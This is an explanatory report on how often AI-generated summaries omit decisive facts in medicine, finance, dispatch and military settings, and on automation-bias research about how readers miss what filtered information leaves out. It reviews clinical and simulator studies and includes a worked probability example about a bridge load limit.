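Two of the 31 summaries put events in the wrong order. Seven contained a time that nobody had stated in the call, either a clock time or the time since the pain began. The prompt probably contributed, because it called for a number of minutes even if the callers had not mentioned one. Raters also noted missing laboratory tests, relevant history and examination findings. They mentioned omissions more often than plain inaccuracies, but the study gives no omission rate.

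Despite these errors, the summaries averaged 4.6 out of 5 overall and 4.8 for usefulness. Two resident physicians listened to each recording and rated its summary, but their agreement was low (average kappa 0.19). Part of the disagreement came from one especially thorough rater, who often pointed to missing information that could change treatment. Averaging that rater's scores with a more lenient colleague's produced higher scores than the thorough rater gave. The team had also selected calls with complete information, so summaries of less clear or complete calls might be worse.

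### Why the rates differ so much

Kahl and colleagues cite an earlier study of 450 clinical notes with an omission rate of 3.45%, far below the 47% for GPT-4's emergency summaries. The two figures may be closer than they look, because the first is a rate per sentence and the second is the share of summaries with at least one omission. If a summary needs 20 facts and the model has a 3.45% chance of omitting each one independently, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.9655²⁰, or about 50%. Omissions probably cluster in difficult cases, which would lower that chance.

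How often omissions occur also depends on how much the summary has to shorten the source. Bedi and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B summarize five kinds of medical text. GPT-5 then used a human-written summary as a guide to judge which source sentences belonged in a good summary, and identified which of those were missing from Llama's.

| Source | Source length ÷ summary length | Source sentences important but missing | Summary sentences unsupported |
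|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 1.6 | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 1.8 | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| Hospital stays | 6.7 | 48.6% | 6.1% |
| Discharge records with many notes | 10.0 | 61.0% | 8.5% |
| Biomedical articles | 12.9 | 43.5% | 4.4% |

Omissions are much more common when the summary is a small fraction of the source's length, while unsupported sentences stay below 9% throughout. The texts also differ in ways other than length, so compression may not be the only cause.

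The 61% figure also reflects a strict standard. An average discharge record had about 359 sentences and its summary about 36. GPT-5 labeled about 219 of the record's sentences as important and missing, far more than a 36-sentence summary could hold. Hospital notes also repeat information, so one missing fact may count several times. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a doctor lacks something essential.

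Omissions were still common when Lin and colleagues had two clinicians review summaries by a more recent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model summarized 25 hospital stays, and in 24 of them both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission. The clinicians saw only the ten most likely omissions per summary, so there may have been more. They may also have confirmed some too easily, because a model-written note explained the background of each passage and the researchers mixed in no harmless passages as a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and models have improved since.

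### What people leave out

A machine's omission rate is hard to interpret without the rate for the people who would otherwise write the summary. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations, and every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered. In the larger of the study's two collections, notes averaged 10.7 such differences, and missing facts were the most common kind. This is a strict test, since a good note leaves out some of the conversation on purpose. Because clinicians' notes also omit facts that matter, researchers who use them as the answer key will miss some of the machine's omissions.

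The most direct comparison is *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), which covers 100 hospital stays of three to six days. Twenty-two physicians rated pairs of summaries, one by the patient's physician and one by GPT-4 Turbo, without knowing which was which. The model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors, compared with 1.82 for the physicians'. Omissions accounted for most of the difference, averaging 1.75 per model summary and 0.86 per physician summary. Fabrications were about equally rare in both.

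Raters nevertheless liked the two kinds of summary equally well. They found the model's summaries shorter and more coherent, and the physicians' more comprehensive. The model made six errors that could cause permanent harm, and the physicians made five. The model omitted about twice as much, but there is little sign that it made more of these worst errors. With so few of them, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

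In a Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from 16 hospital departments. In each pair, a physician wrote one summary and GPT-4o, running inside Epic's software, wrote the other. The median completeness score was 4.5 out of 5 for the model and 5 for the physicians, and correctness was the same. Both raters said they would trust 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or lower for completeness, and half of those omitted the clinical course, which a discharge summary is mainly meant to convey.

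Length accounts for some of this gap, since the physicians' summaries averaged 204 words and the model's 124. The Dutch raters didn't see the full patient records. They could notice when a summary seemed incomplete, or when a fact appeared in only one of the two, but not when both had left out the same fact. The scores may therefore make both the model's and the physicians' summaries look more complete than they were.

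Physicians usually write discharge summaries at the end of a stay, with at least some time to think. Emergency physicians have less time, and the results in emergency medicine are mixed. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored slightly higher than the model's for completeness (4.16 against 4.00 out of 5) and clearly higher for patient safety (4.50 against 4.06).

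Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, found that GPT-4o scored higher than physicians for completeness on "one-liners," the single sentences emergency physicians use to sum up a patient's history and complaint. Across 99 visits, GPT-4o's sentences scored 3.69 and the physicians' scored 3.25. Both were limited to one sentence, so the physicians couldn't raise their score by writing more. The physicians had written theirs during real shifts.

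The design favored the model, however. Raters judged both sentences against the notes that GPT-4o had received, so anything a physician had learned at the bedside could look unsupported. Only one rater scored each case. The researchers treat the model's lead as an upper limit. Without examples of good one-liners in its prompt, GPT-4o presented chronic conditions as new complaints and attributed old test results to the current visit.

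People and models may also omit the same things. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one fabrication in 50 machine drafts. Six physicians wrote their own notes on the same cases, and in 21 of 36 comparisons they left out the same item as the model. The researchers conclude that those items mattered little. They may be right, but the physicians included the item in the other 15, and doctors can overlook the same important item.

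### Military, dispatch and aviation summaries

No published study appears to report how often machine summaries of military message traffic, 911 calls or notices to pilots omit a fact the reader needed. The public research closest to these settings mostly measures other things, though armed forces and vendors may have measured such omissions privately.

For intelligence work, *SmartBook* (2023) describes a system that drafts situation reports. An expert analyst edited 94 of its summaries to a professional standard and left 15% of them unchanged. The error categories include missing information, but the share of edited summaries is not an omission rate, because the analyst also corrected inaccurate and irrelevant statements and added new insights. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compares model-written situation reports with human-written ones, a format that the United Nations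 uses in humanitarian emergencies. Even a good omission rate for those reports would not apply directly to a night of radio messages.

*MA-Bench* (2026) tests military planning and comes close to measuring omission and distortion in summaries. In one invented scenario, a brief loses credit for omitting a declared no-fly zone. Another item penalizes a brief for distorting certainty by presenting the suspected role of an Iranian proxy as confirmed when the intelligence summary gives it only moderate confidence. But the models also have to work out plans and information needs that the source doesn't spell out, so the overall score mixes summarizing with planning.

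*LogiDebrief* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.2 could review 911 calls after the fact. The model's success rate fell from about 78% to 42% as calls grew from 1,800 to 3,000 tokens. The drop is a reason for caution with long calls, but the test measured reviews, not summaries for responders. In aviation, *Knots* (2025) uses models to turn notices to pilots into structured data, which is a different task from shortening them.

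A command post or dispatch center could measure how often its summaries omit decisive facts by having experienced staff mark those facts in past cases and check the summaries for them. If staff found no omissions in 100 summaries, the true share of summaries with an omission could be as high as 3%, because at that rate about one in 20 samples of 100 would contain none. To lower that limit to 0.3%, staff would have to check about 1,000 summaries without finding an omission.

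## When a missing fact changes the decision

An omission does harm only if the reader would have chosen differently with the missing fact. A duty officer who finds no load limit in the summary for a bridge still has to decide whether 60-tonne vehicles can cross, and will probably assume that they can. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how often such summaries include a hazard when one exists, which the officer rarely knows.

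### What the officer can conclude from silence

Let p be the chance, before the officer opens the summary, that the bridge has a hazard such as a lowered load limit. Let r be the chance that the summary mentions a hazard that exists, and assume that it never mentions one that doesn't. A summary without a hazard can then arise in two ways. The bridge may have a hazard that the summary omits, which has a probability of p(1 − r), or the bridge may be sound, which has a probability of 1 − p. After reading such a summary, the officer should put the chance of a hazard at

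p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + 1 − p].

Suppose p, the chance that the bridge has a hazard on a given evening, is 10%. Over 1,000 evenings, the bridge has a hazard on 100 and is sound on 900. If r, the share of hazards that the summaries mention, is 99%, they omit one of the 100. The officer then reads 901 summaries that mention no hazard, and one of them is misleading, so the chance of a hazard when the summary mentions none is about 0.1%. If r is 80%, the summaries omit 20 hazards, and that chance rises to 20 in 920, or about 2.2%.

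Whether 2.2% is low enough to cross depends on how much worse a collapse is than a detour. If a collapse is 100 times as bad, and every omitted hazard would bring the bridge down, the officer should detour whenever the chance of a hazard is above 1%. An officer who believes that r is 99% will cross, which is the wrong choice if r is really 80%. In that case, crossing on all 920 evenings would do as much harm as 2,000 detours, while detouring every time would mean 920.

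With these costs, the summaries have to mention about 91% of hazards before their silence justifies crossing. The required figure rises with the danger.

| Chance of a hazard beforehand | Chance after silence if r is 99% | Chance after silence if r is 80% | r needed to justify crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.2% | anything above 0 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 91% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 7.9% | 98% |

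The officer most needs reliable summaries on evenings when a hazard is most likely, such as after shelling. Those evenings probably also bring the most messages, and a 150-word summary has to leave out more when it covers 200 messages than when it covers 40.

An officer learns r slowly from experience. With p at 10% and r at 80%, a summary silently omits a hazard on 2% of evenings, so an officer has a 36% chance of using the summaries for 50 evenings without one such omission. Some omissions will also go undiscovered because the convoy happened to take another route. Published scores don't supply r either, because r is the coverage of one kind of fact, and models keep some kinds much better than others.

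The 2.2% figure assumes that summaries never invent a hazard. If they invented one for 5% of sound bridges, the figure would rise only to 2.3%.

### "Load limit not stated"

So far, r has combined the chance that the engineers report the hazard with the chance that the summary keeps their report. If the engineers report 90% of hazards and the summary keeps 89% of those reports, r is about 80%, although neither figure looks alarming by itself.

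Now suppose the summary contains the line "load limit not stated." If the line is true, the messages contained no limit for the model to drop, and the officer only has to work out why the engineers didn't report one. That depends on what they usually report. If they radio only bad news and report 90% of hazards, the chance of a hazard is 10 in 910, or 1.1%. If they report the limit after every inspection, its absence probably means that nobody has inspected the bridge, and the chance stays at about 10%. Both figures are above the 1% threshold, so the officer should detour, or call the engineers if there is time.

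A hazard may be less likely after this line (1.1%) than after silence (2.2%). The line helps mainly by correcting the estimate of an officer who trusted the summary too much and put the chance at 0.1%. It also shows the officer which question is still open.

The "not stated" line could be wrong. In the bridge case, one of the forty messages gave the new limit, and a model that overlooked it could still write "not stated." The officer would be misinformed about the messages but would still know to ask about the load. "No load restrictions" would be far worse, because the officer would think the question had been answered. Shukla and colleagues found a similar error in a summary that described abnormal blood pressure as "within normal limits."

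### Missing branches on a fault tree

People seem to adjust far too little for what a list leaves out, even when told that the list is incomplete. The classic evidence comes from experiments by the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), which *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes.

One experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, to show why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems." College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some students saw a tree with only three named branches and "all other problems." The instructions warned every group that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities.

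Students who took the warning seriously should have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems." With the full tree, students attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief combined, and 7.8% to other problems. When those three branches were missing, "all other problems" should have received 46.8% but received only 14%.

| Who saw a pruned tree | Missing branches | Share due to "all other problems" | Share it received |
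|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. On the same pruned tree, though, the mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing branches' share into "all other problems," compared with about a sixth for the students. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the difference may be due to chance.

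In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. This result is closer to the officer's situation, because hiding some causes of a failure made the failure itself seem less likely.

Later researchers questioned the explanation more than the result. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate three possible reasons for the result. The missing causes may not come to mind. People may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, so someone who counts a faulty starter under "battery" hasn't forgotten it. Or they may find the tree credible and assume that it lists the main causes. This amounts to believing that r is high, which is an error only if it isn't.

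*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) proposes instead that people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Across five studies, the effect was weaker among people who knew the subject better, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it. On a pruned tree with four branches, people who did this would start at 25% for each branch and stop between 25% and the correct figure.

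All three groups in the table stayed below 25%, so equal shares can't fully explain the results. People probably didn't think of some of the missing causes, or thought they were unimportant, because the tree didn't show them.

Readers of a machine summary usually have less help than these students did, because a summary seldom has a line for "all other problems" or a warning about specific gaps. But the students were estimating percentages for a hypothetical car, and someone responsible for a convoy might think harder about what could be missing.

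### Diagnoses that nobody listed

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found that doctors also neglect possibilities that a description leaves out. They asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above." The other half were given a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis.

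Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%, while doctors with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%. Doctors with the short list also rated gastroenteritis about twice as likely, at 31% against 16%. All the doctors knew about appendicitis, so the short list withheld no medical knowledge from them.

In another of their experiments, 148 fourth-year medical students in Toronto read about a 43-year-old journalist with lupus who took steroids and had a fever and a headache. For half of them, the case ended with a remark that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis." For the others, the remark listed five diagnoses, including an infection inside the skull and a bleed around the brain. The symptoms and history were the same for both groups, but only 20% of students with the short remark recommended a CT scan of the head, compared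 with 32% of those with the long one. The experiment can't show which group was right, and a list of frightening possibilities could just as easily lead to unnecessary scans.

Redelmeier and colleagues asked each of 52 physicians in Tel Aviv to estimate the chance of one of four outcomes for a heart attack patient, ranging from death in the hospital to survival for more than ten years. The physicians knew that others were judging the remaining outcomes, so the question gave them no hint about which was likely. The four average estimates added up to 164% instead of 100%. The students' answers could have been a sensible response to a hint, since people usually mention what they think is important, but a hint can't explain the physicians' estimates.

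That answer works well for the heart attack case but less well for the CT scan, where a remark that names only sinusitis does sound like a colleague's opinion. Readers of a machine summary face the same ambiguity. They may take its choice of facts for someone's judgment of what matters, even if no person made one.

### Summaries that reverse an investment decision

Lee and colleagues measured how often machine summaries change a decision. They used the management commentary in 300 quarterly filings by large American companies and the transcripts of 297 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors and analysts. GPT-5.4 mini condensed each source into a fixed number of bullet points that came to a little over 4% of the original length.

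Two other language models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as the investors. Each model read a text three times and each time gave separate probabilities that the outlook was bearish, neutral or bullish. The researchers averaged the three readings and counted the most probable label as the decision. The flip rate is the share of documents for which the summary and the full source led to different decisions.

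Language models can give different answers to the same text, so some decisions would change even if no summary were used. The researchers estimated how often this happens by having the models read the full source again.

| | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed by rereading the source | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Decisions changed by the summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Flips undone by restoring caveats | 37% | 33% |
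| Flips undone by adding other facts | 16–19% | 19–27% |

The summaries changed more than four times as many decisions as rereading did. The result also held when Gemini chose among five labels, from strongly bearish to strongly bullish, instead of three, with flip rates of 36.0% and 30.7%.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers split the filings into single facts and sorted them by function. Headline facts carried the main investment signal. Readers needed context facts to judge how much weight to give that signal. These were caveats, comparisons, offsetting developments and prior expectations. For example, in a Lockheed Martin earnings call, management described the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, as fluid and not yet quantifiable. Without that caveat, a summary could make the opportunity look like expected revenue.

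The share of context facts fell from 25% in the filings to 9% in the summaries. Adding the missing context facts back to summaries that had flipped a decision restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16 to 19% of cases, perhaps because some decisions were so close that any extra text could tip them. The context facts themselves therefore account for roughly 20 percentage points of the recovery.

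Lost caveats explain only some of the flipped decisions. On filings, nearly two thirds of the flips remained after the researchers restored the caveats. Summaries of earnings calls kept most of their context facts but still flipped a quarter of the decisions. Restoring the missing context helped little more than adding other facts did.

Some of the remaining flips probably come from the choice of evidence. When four models summarized the same documents, any two led to the same decision only about 75% of the time. Some models' summaries made decisions more bearish, and others made them more bullish. An investor who changed summarizing software could therefore reach a different decision on about one company in four, even if nothing about the companies had changed.

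On a subset of 150 documents, letting summaries grow from 5 bullet points to 40 moved the probabilities closer to those from the full source, but decisions still flipped much more often than when the full source was reread.

A more specific instruction, to keep the comparison, caveat or offsetting signal that made each point interpretable, worked better. It lowered the flip rate on filings from 31.5% to 21.2%, with summaries of about the same length. Having an AI agent choose among several such summaries lowered it to 19.5%. On earnings calls, the specific instruction lowered the flip rate only from 24.9% to 22.1%, which could be chance. In Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, however, a general request for accuracy usually made overbroad conclusions more common. An instruction that names what to keep may be easier for a model to follow than a request for accuracy, though the two studies used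 different models and texts.

A changed decision is also not necessarily a mistake, because the decision based on the full source may have been wrong. Lee and colleagues found that, in a commercial system that forecasts share returns, ordinary summaries reduced the correlation between predicted and actual returns by about an eighth compared with full documents. Summaries chosen by their own method increased it by 8.3%. A shorter text can therefore lead to better forecasts than the full source, at least in an automated system.

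### Whether people change their decisions too

All the decision makers in the flip-rate experiment were language models, so the 31.5% is not an estimate for human analysts, let alone for officers or doctors. The models had only the text and their training to work from, and they couldn't contact anyone. An officer who crossed the bridge last week, or heard the engineers discuss a pier, might notice that something was missing. But people also get tired and skip lines, so their flip rate could be higher or lower than the models'.

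The closest evidence from human readers concerns shopping. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* reports an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or machine summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

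This is a large effect, but the experiment used reviews whose tone had changed drastically in the summary, for example from negative to positive. Across all the reviews tested, the summaries changed the sentiment in 26.5% of cases, so the effect of a typical summary would be smaller. The six models tested were also weaker than today's leading ones. Five were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and the sixth was the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experiment also doesn't separate omission from distortion. A summary could make a headlamp sound better by leaving out or softening the complaint about its battery.

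The shopping experiment shows that people, like language models, can decide differently after reading a summary than after reading its source. Redelmeier and colleagues' CT scan experiment is closer to an urgent decision and isolates the effect of leaving possibilities out, but a person, not a machine, wrote the short remark, and the source was a single paragraph.

Nobody appears to have published a flip-rate experiment with officers, dispatchers or emergency doctors. Such a test is harder to run on people than on models because someone who has read forty messages can't read them again as if for the first time. Researchers would therefore need separate groups for the source and the summary. They would also need to know how often two people with the same messages disagree, since that rate would replace the 7.0% from rereading.

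## What crews overlook when a system filters information for them

Since the 1990s, psychologists have given pilots, soldiers and naval officers aids that select information for them, usually in a simulator, and recorded what they then failed to notice. The aids were alarms, arrows and recommendations, and none produced prose. But unlike the flip-rate experiment, these experiments tested people, and several tested professionals on tasks close to their own jobs. Their best-known result is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of using other available evidence.

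### An aid that stayed silent six times

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the clearest figures, from an experiment published in 1999 in which 80 students flew a simplified flight simulation on a desktop computer. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the plane passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

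Each student faced 100 events over eight trials. The aid failed to announce six of them. On another six it gave a false instruction, which the gauges or the map contradicted.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 94% | 82% |
| Missed, of the 6 events that the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
| Obeyed, of the 6 false instructions | 65% | – |
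| Correct responses to all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, although the gauges and map on the same screen showed them. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six false instructions, and only one followed none.

The 3% figure overstates how alert the students without the aid were, because any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the six unannounced events. On ordinary events only the correct response counted, and they failed 18% of the time. Overall, the students with the aid did better, with about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed.

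That trade-off is worthwhile if all errors are equally harmful. But if an error on those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the students would have been better off without the aid. An average score is therefore a poor way to judge an aid that occasionally hides something dangerous.

Excessive trust doesn't explain the result well. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students guessed that it announced 81%. In the bridge example, this corresponds to underestimating r, the chance that the aid mentions a hazard that exists. Anyone who acted on the belief that the aid missed about a fifth of events would have kept watching the gauges.

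A more likely explanation is that the aid changed where the students looked. If they stopped checking the gauges until the aid told them to, they would miss events it didn't announce, even if they never concluded that its silence meant all was well. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more false instructions (0.66). The attention they saved had no visible benefit, since students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it.

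In Skitka's next experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with a similar aid, and the pairs did no better than the individuals. On average, the students missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of six false instructions. Those acting as copilots also had to work through a set of two-digit multiplications, which left them little time to watch the gauges, but real copilots have other work too.

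The students whose training explained both kinds of error obeyed 2.59 false instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed about as many unannounced events as everyone else. A false instruction gives a trained person something to check, but nothing prompts them to apply the training when an event goes unannounced.

### Pilots who shut down a healthy engine

Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which airline-type cockpit displays showed a false engine-fire message during simulated flights. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterward, the pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be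 safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots knew the right rule but did not apply it. The article mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerized airliners fly scenarios in which the automation failed, and asked them how they had made their decisions. The pilots were likely to "remember" signs that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This can make interviews less reliable for investigating a bad decision, because an officer who acted on a summary might sincerely recall a supporting message that never existed.

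The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. When Mosier and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel responsible, so a rule that names one officer as responsible for verifying a summary could change very little.

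### A highlighted tank and an unmarked nuclear device

In both of these experiments, people missed things only when the aid failed, but an aid can also cause misses when it works as intended. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested a helmet display that points soldiers toward targets. In a virtual-reality room, sixteen people, eight of them military, searched images of hilly terrain for tanks, soldiers and land mines. For half the targets, an arrow showed which way to look and turned into a marker once the target came into view.

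Sometimes the scene also contained a nuclear device. Participants were told that reporting it took priority over everything else, but no arrow pointed to it. The arrows helped people find the ordinary targets and drew their attention away from the device. The researchers call this cognitive tunneling. People also overlook rare things without guidance, but rarity can't be the whole explanation if the arrows made the problem worse.

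The tunneling was weaker when the display tied its symbols to positions in the terrain instead of a fixed place on the screen. Perhaps people saw more of the landscape because their eyes followed the symbols across it. But the sample was small, half the participants were civilians, and the landscape didn't move, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a soldier on patrol would miss a device.

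This experiment may be the most relevant of the group for readers of summaries. The summary of the forty messages correctly gives three decisive facts about the river crossing. Each works like an arrow, pointing the duty officer to something true and urgent. An officer busy with those three facts is less likely to wonder about the bridge's load limit, so the accurate parts of the summary can make its omission harder to notice.

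### Telling the crew what is wrong or what to do

The harm a wrong aid does depends partly on whether it describes the situation or recommends an action. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested this with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which described the icing, and nine had a command display, which showed how to respond.

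Both displays improved the pilots' handling of the ice when the information was accurate, but when it was wrong, pilots with a display did worse than pilots with none. The harm was greatest with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. A pilot can still compare a wrong description with how the aircraft feels before choosing an action, but following a wrong command skips that step.

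Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar difference in a military setting, in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants had to decide quickly which targets to engage, with aids that either organized the relevant information or suggested decisions. Reliable aids made the participants faster. With the more reliable set of aids, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. With the less reliable set, both kinds of aid reduced accuracy when they were wrong.

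Neither experiment was large, and with nine pilots per group, the results could be due to chance. But the two results agree, and they also apply to wording. "Engineers report a 40-tonne limit" is a status report, and an officer who knows that the convoy weighs less can still use the bridge. "Heavy vehicles to use crossing 3" is a command, and if the model has confused the crossings, it gives the officer no figure to check. However, status reports protect only against facts that the summary gets wrong. They don't help if the summary omits the load limit altogether.

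### What the US Navy learned from TADMUS

The US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program tried to help crews cope with too much information without hiding any of it. The program followed two disasters in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 the captain of the USS Stark did not engage an approaching aircraft, which then attacked the ship. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that the ship's captain mistook for a threat.

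According to *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), a warship's crew needs about twelve kinds of data to judge an unknown aircraft, and two or three are seldom enough. An aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not a threat and one below 10,000 feet may be, but many fly in between. A low aircraft that slows down may be aiming a weapon or slowing for some other reason. Changes in the readings over time are often more informative than any single reading, so the crew has to remember earlier values for several aircraft at once.

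In tests on their existing displays, which had no automatic filter, experienced crews struggled to keep track of data that was on their screens. They confused track 7003 with track 7033, or remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one. Some formed an early view of an aircraft and kept it whatever came in later.

*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display that the program built for captains and their tactical action officers. The designers chose to arrange the data rather than filter or extensively process it. For example, the display drew an aircraft's past path next to the weapon ranges of both the aircraft and the ship, so that nobody had to remember the path.

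One panel, called "basis for assessment," showed why the system rated an aircraft as a threat, a non-threat or unknown. It listed the evidence for and against that rating, what was still unknown, and the assumptions needed to accept the rating. For instance, to treat an aircraft as a threat, a captain might have to assume that it carried a weapon. Seeing that assumption listed, the captain could send a friendly aircraft to check for one.

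Eight expert teams tested an early version of the new display in a simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the new display added. Five independent experts had decided which aircraft and ships mattered most. With the new display, the teams identified significantly more of these contacts early and midway through a scenario. By the end the difference had disappeared, probably because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. The teams also took more of the required defensive actions in time, and they spent less time asking each other for basic data.

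The result for early identification is more solid than the one for defensive actions, because the researchers scored the actions with a modified version of an index that raters had found hard to agree on. Johnston, Paris and Smith describe that difficulty in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, the plan for the program's last experiment.

The test also leaves open whether showing the evidence was what helped, because the researchers lacked the resources to test the panels separately. Officers rated the evidence panel as substantially helpful when data conflicted and they had time, but they spent more of the scenario looking at the panels that gave an aircraft's status at a glance. They also found the panels made mostly of text harder to use, which suggests that hurried readers may not study a written list of assumptions. The researchers did not plant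 errors in the display's ratings, so it is unknown whether its list of contrary evidence would have kept a crew from trusting a wrong rating.

### From an alarm to a paragraph

How much of this applies to a written summary depends on what else the reader can see. In the student experiment, the correct answer was always on the same screen and could be checked at a glance. The officer with forty unread messages has no such gauge. Readers who never open the source and know nothing else about the matter will miss every fact the summary omits, however skeptical they are, so the 41% does not estimate how often readers would miss an omitted fact.

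Crews can also infer less from an omission in a prose summary than from a silent alarm. An engine-fire alarm has known sensors and a set threshold. When it is silent, either no reading has crossed the threshold or the equipment has failed, and engineers can estimate how often it fails. A prose summary has no list of things it will always mention, so the same software may include a load limit on a quiet evening and omit it on a busy one.

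Readers may be more careful with a summary because they know it leaves things out, whereas the students' aid was supposed to announce every event. But the students also knew that their aid was unreliable, and even overestimated how often it failed, and they still didn't watch the gauges closely enough. The students and mechanics who saw incomplete fault trees had a warning too, and they adjusted far too little. Knowing that something may be missing seems to offer little protection when nothing indicates what it is.

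The cockpit findings apply more directly to false statements in a summary than to omissions. Suppose an officer reads in a summary that engineers have cleared the bridge, but hears on the radio that they are still at the pier. The officer is in much the same position as a pilot who sees a fire message and normal engine readings. The pilots' behavior suggests that the officer could believe the summary over the radio, although a single line of text may be less persuasive than a cockpit warning.

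The most direct test would give crews summaries with one decisive fact removed, keep the source available to them, and count how many people noticed the omission. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (2026), Nias, Aryal and colleagues studied an earlier step, how language-model answers come across to readers. The cases included whether an approaching object is a ship and whether to engage an adversary's vessel or retreat. Raters scored 240 answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how plausible they seemed and how openly they showed their assumptions, sources or reasoning.

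Average scores for plausibility and for how easily someone could act on the answer fell between 3.4 and 4.2, but openness about the grounds for an answer averaged only 2.43. Raters can evidently find an answer sensible and usable while noticing that it gives little basis for what it says. Agreement between the raters was poor, at 0.04 to 0.23 on a scale that reads like Cohen's kappa, and was lowest on how uncertain an answer seemed. The raters also had no decision to make, so their scores can't show whether an officer would have acted on the answers.

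If that disagreement is real and not just a product of the scoring, two officers could read the same paragraph and disagree about how certain its claims are. An alarm doesn't have this problem, because it is either sounding or not.

### Options that never reach the commander

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that the main danger in military AI is that the system removes all but one possible target before the commander looks, so the commander can only approve the one on the screen. Talbert calls this the triage trap and argues that "automation bias" is the wrong name for it, because in automation bias the commander still sees several possible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends.

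Training people to be skeptical can help if they have something to compare, but it does little for a commander who has never heard of a second target. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

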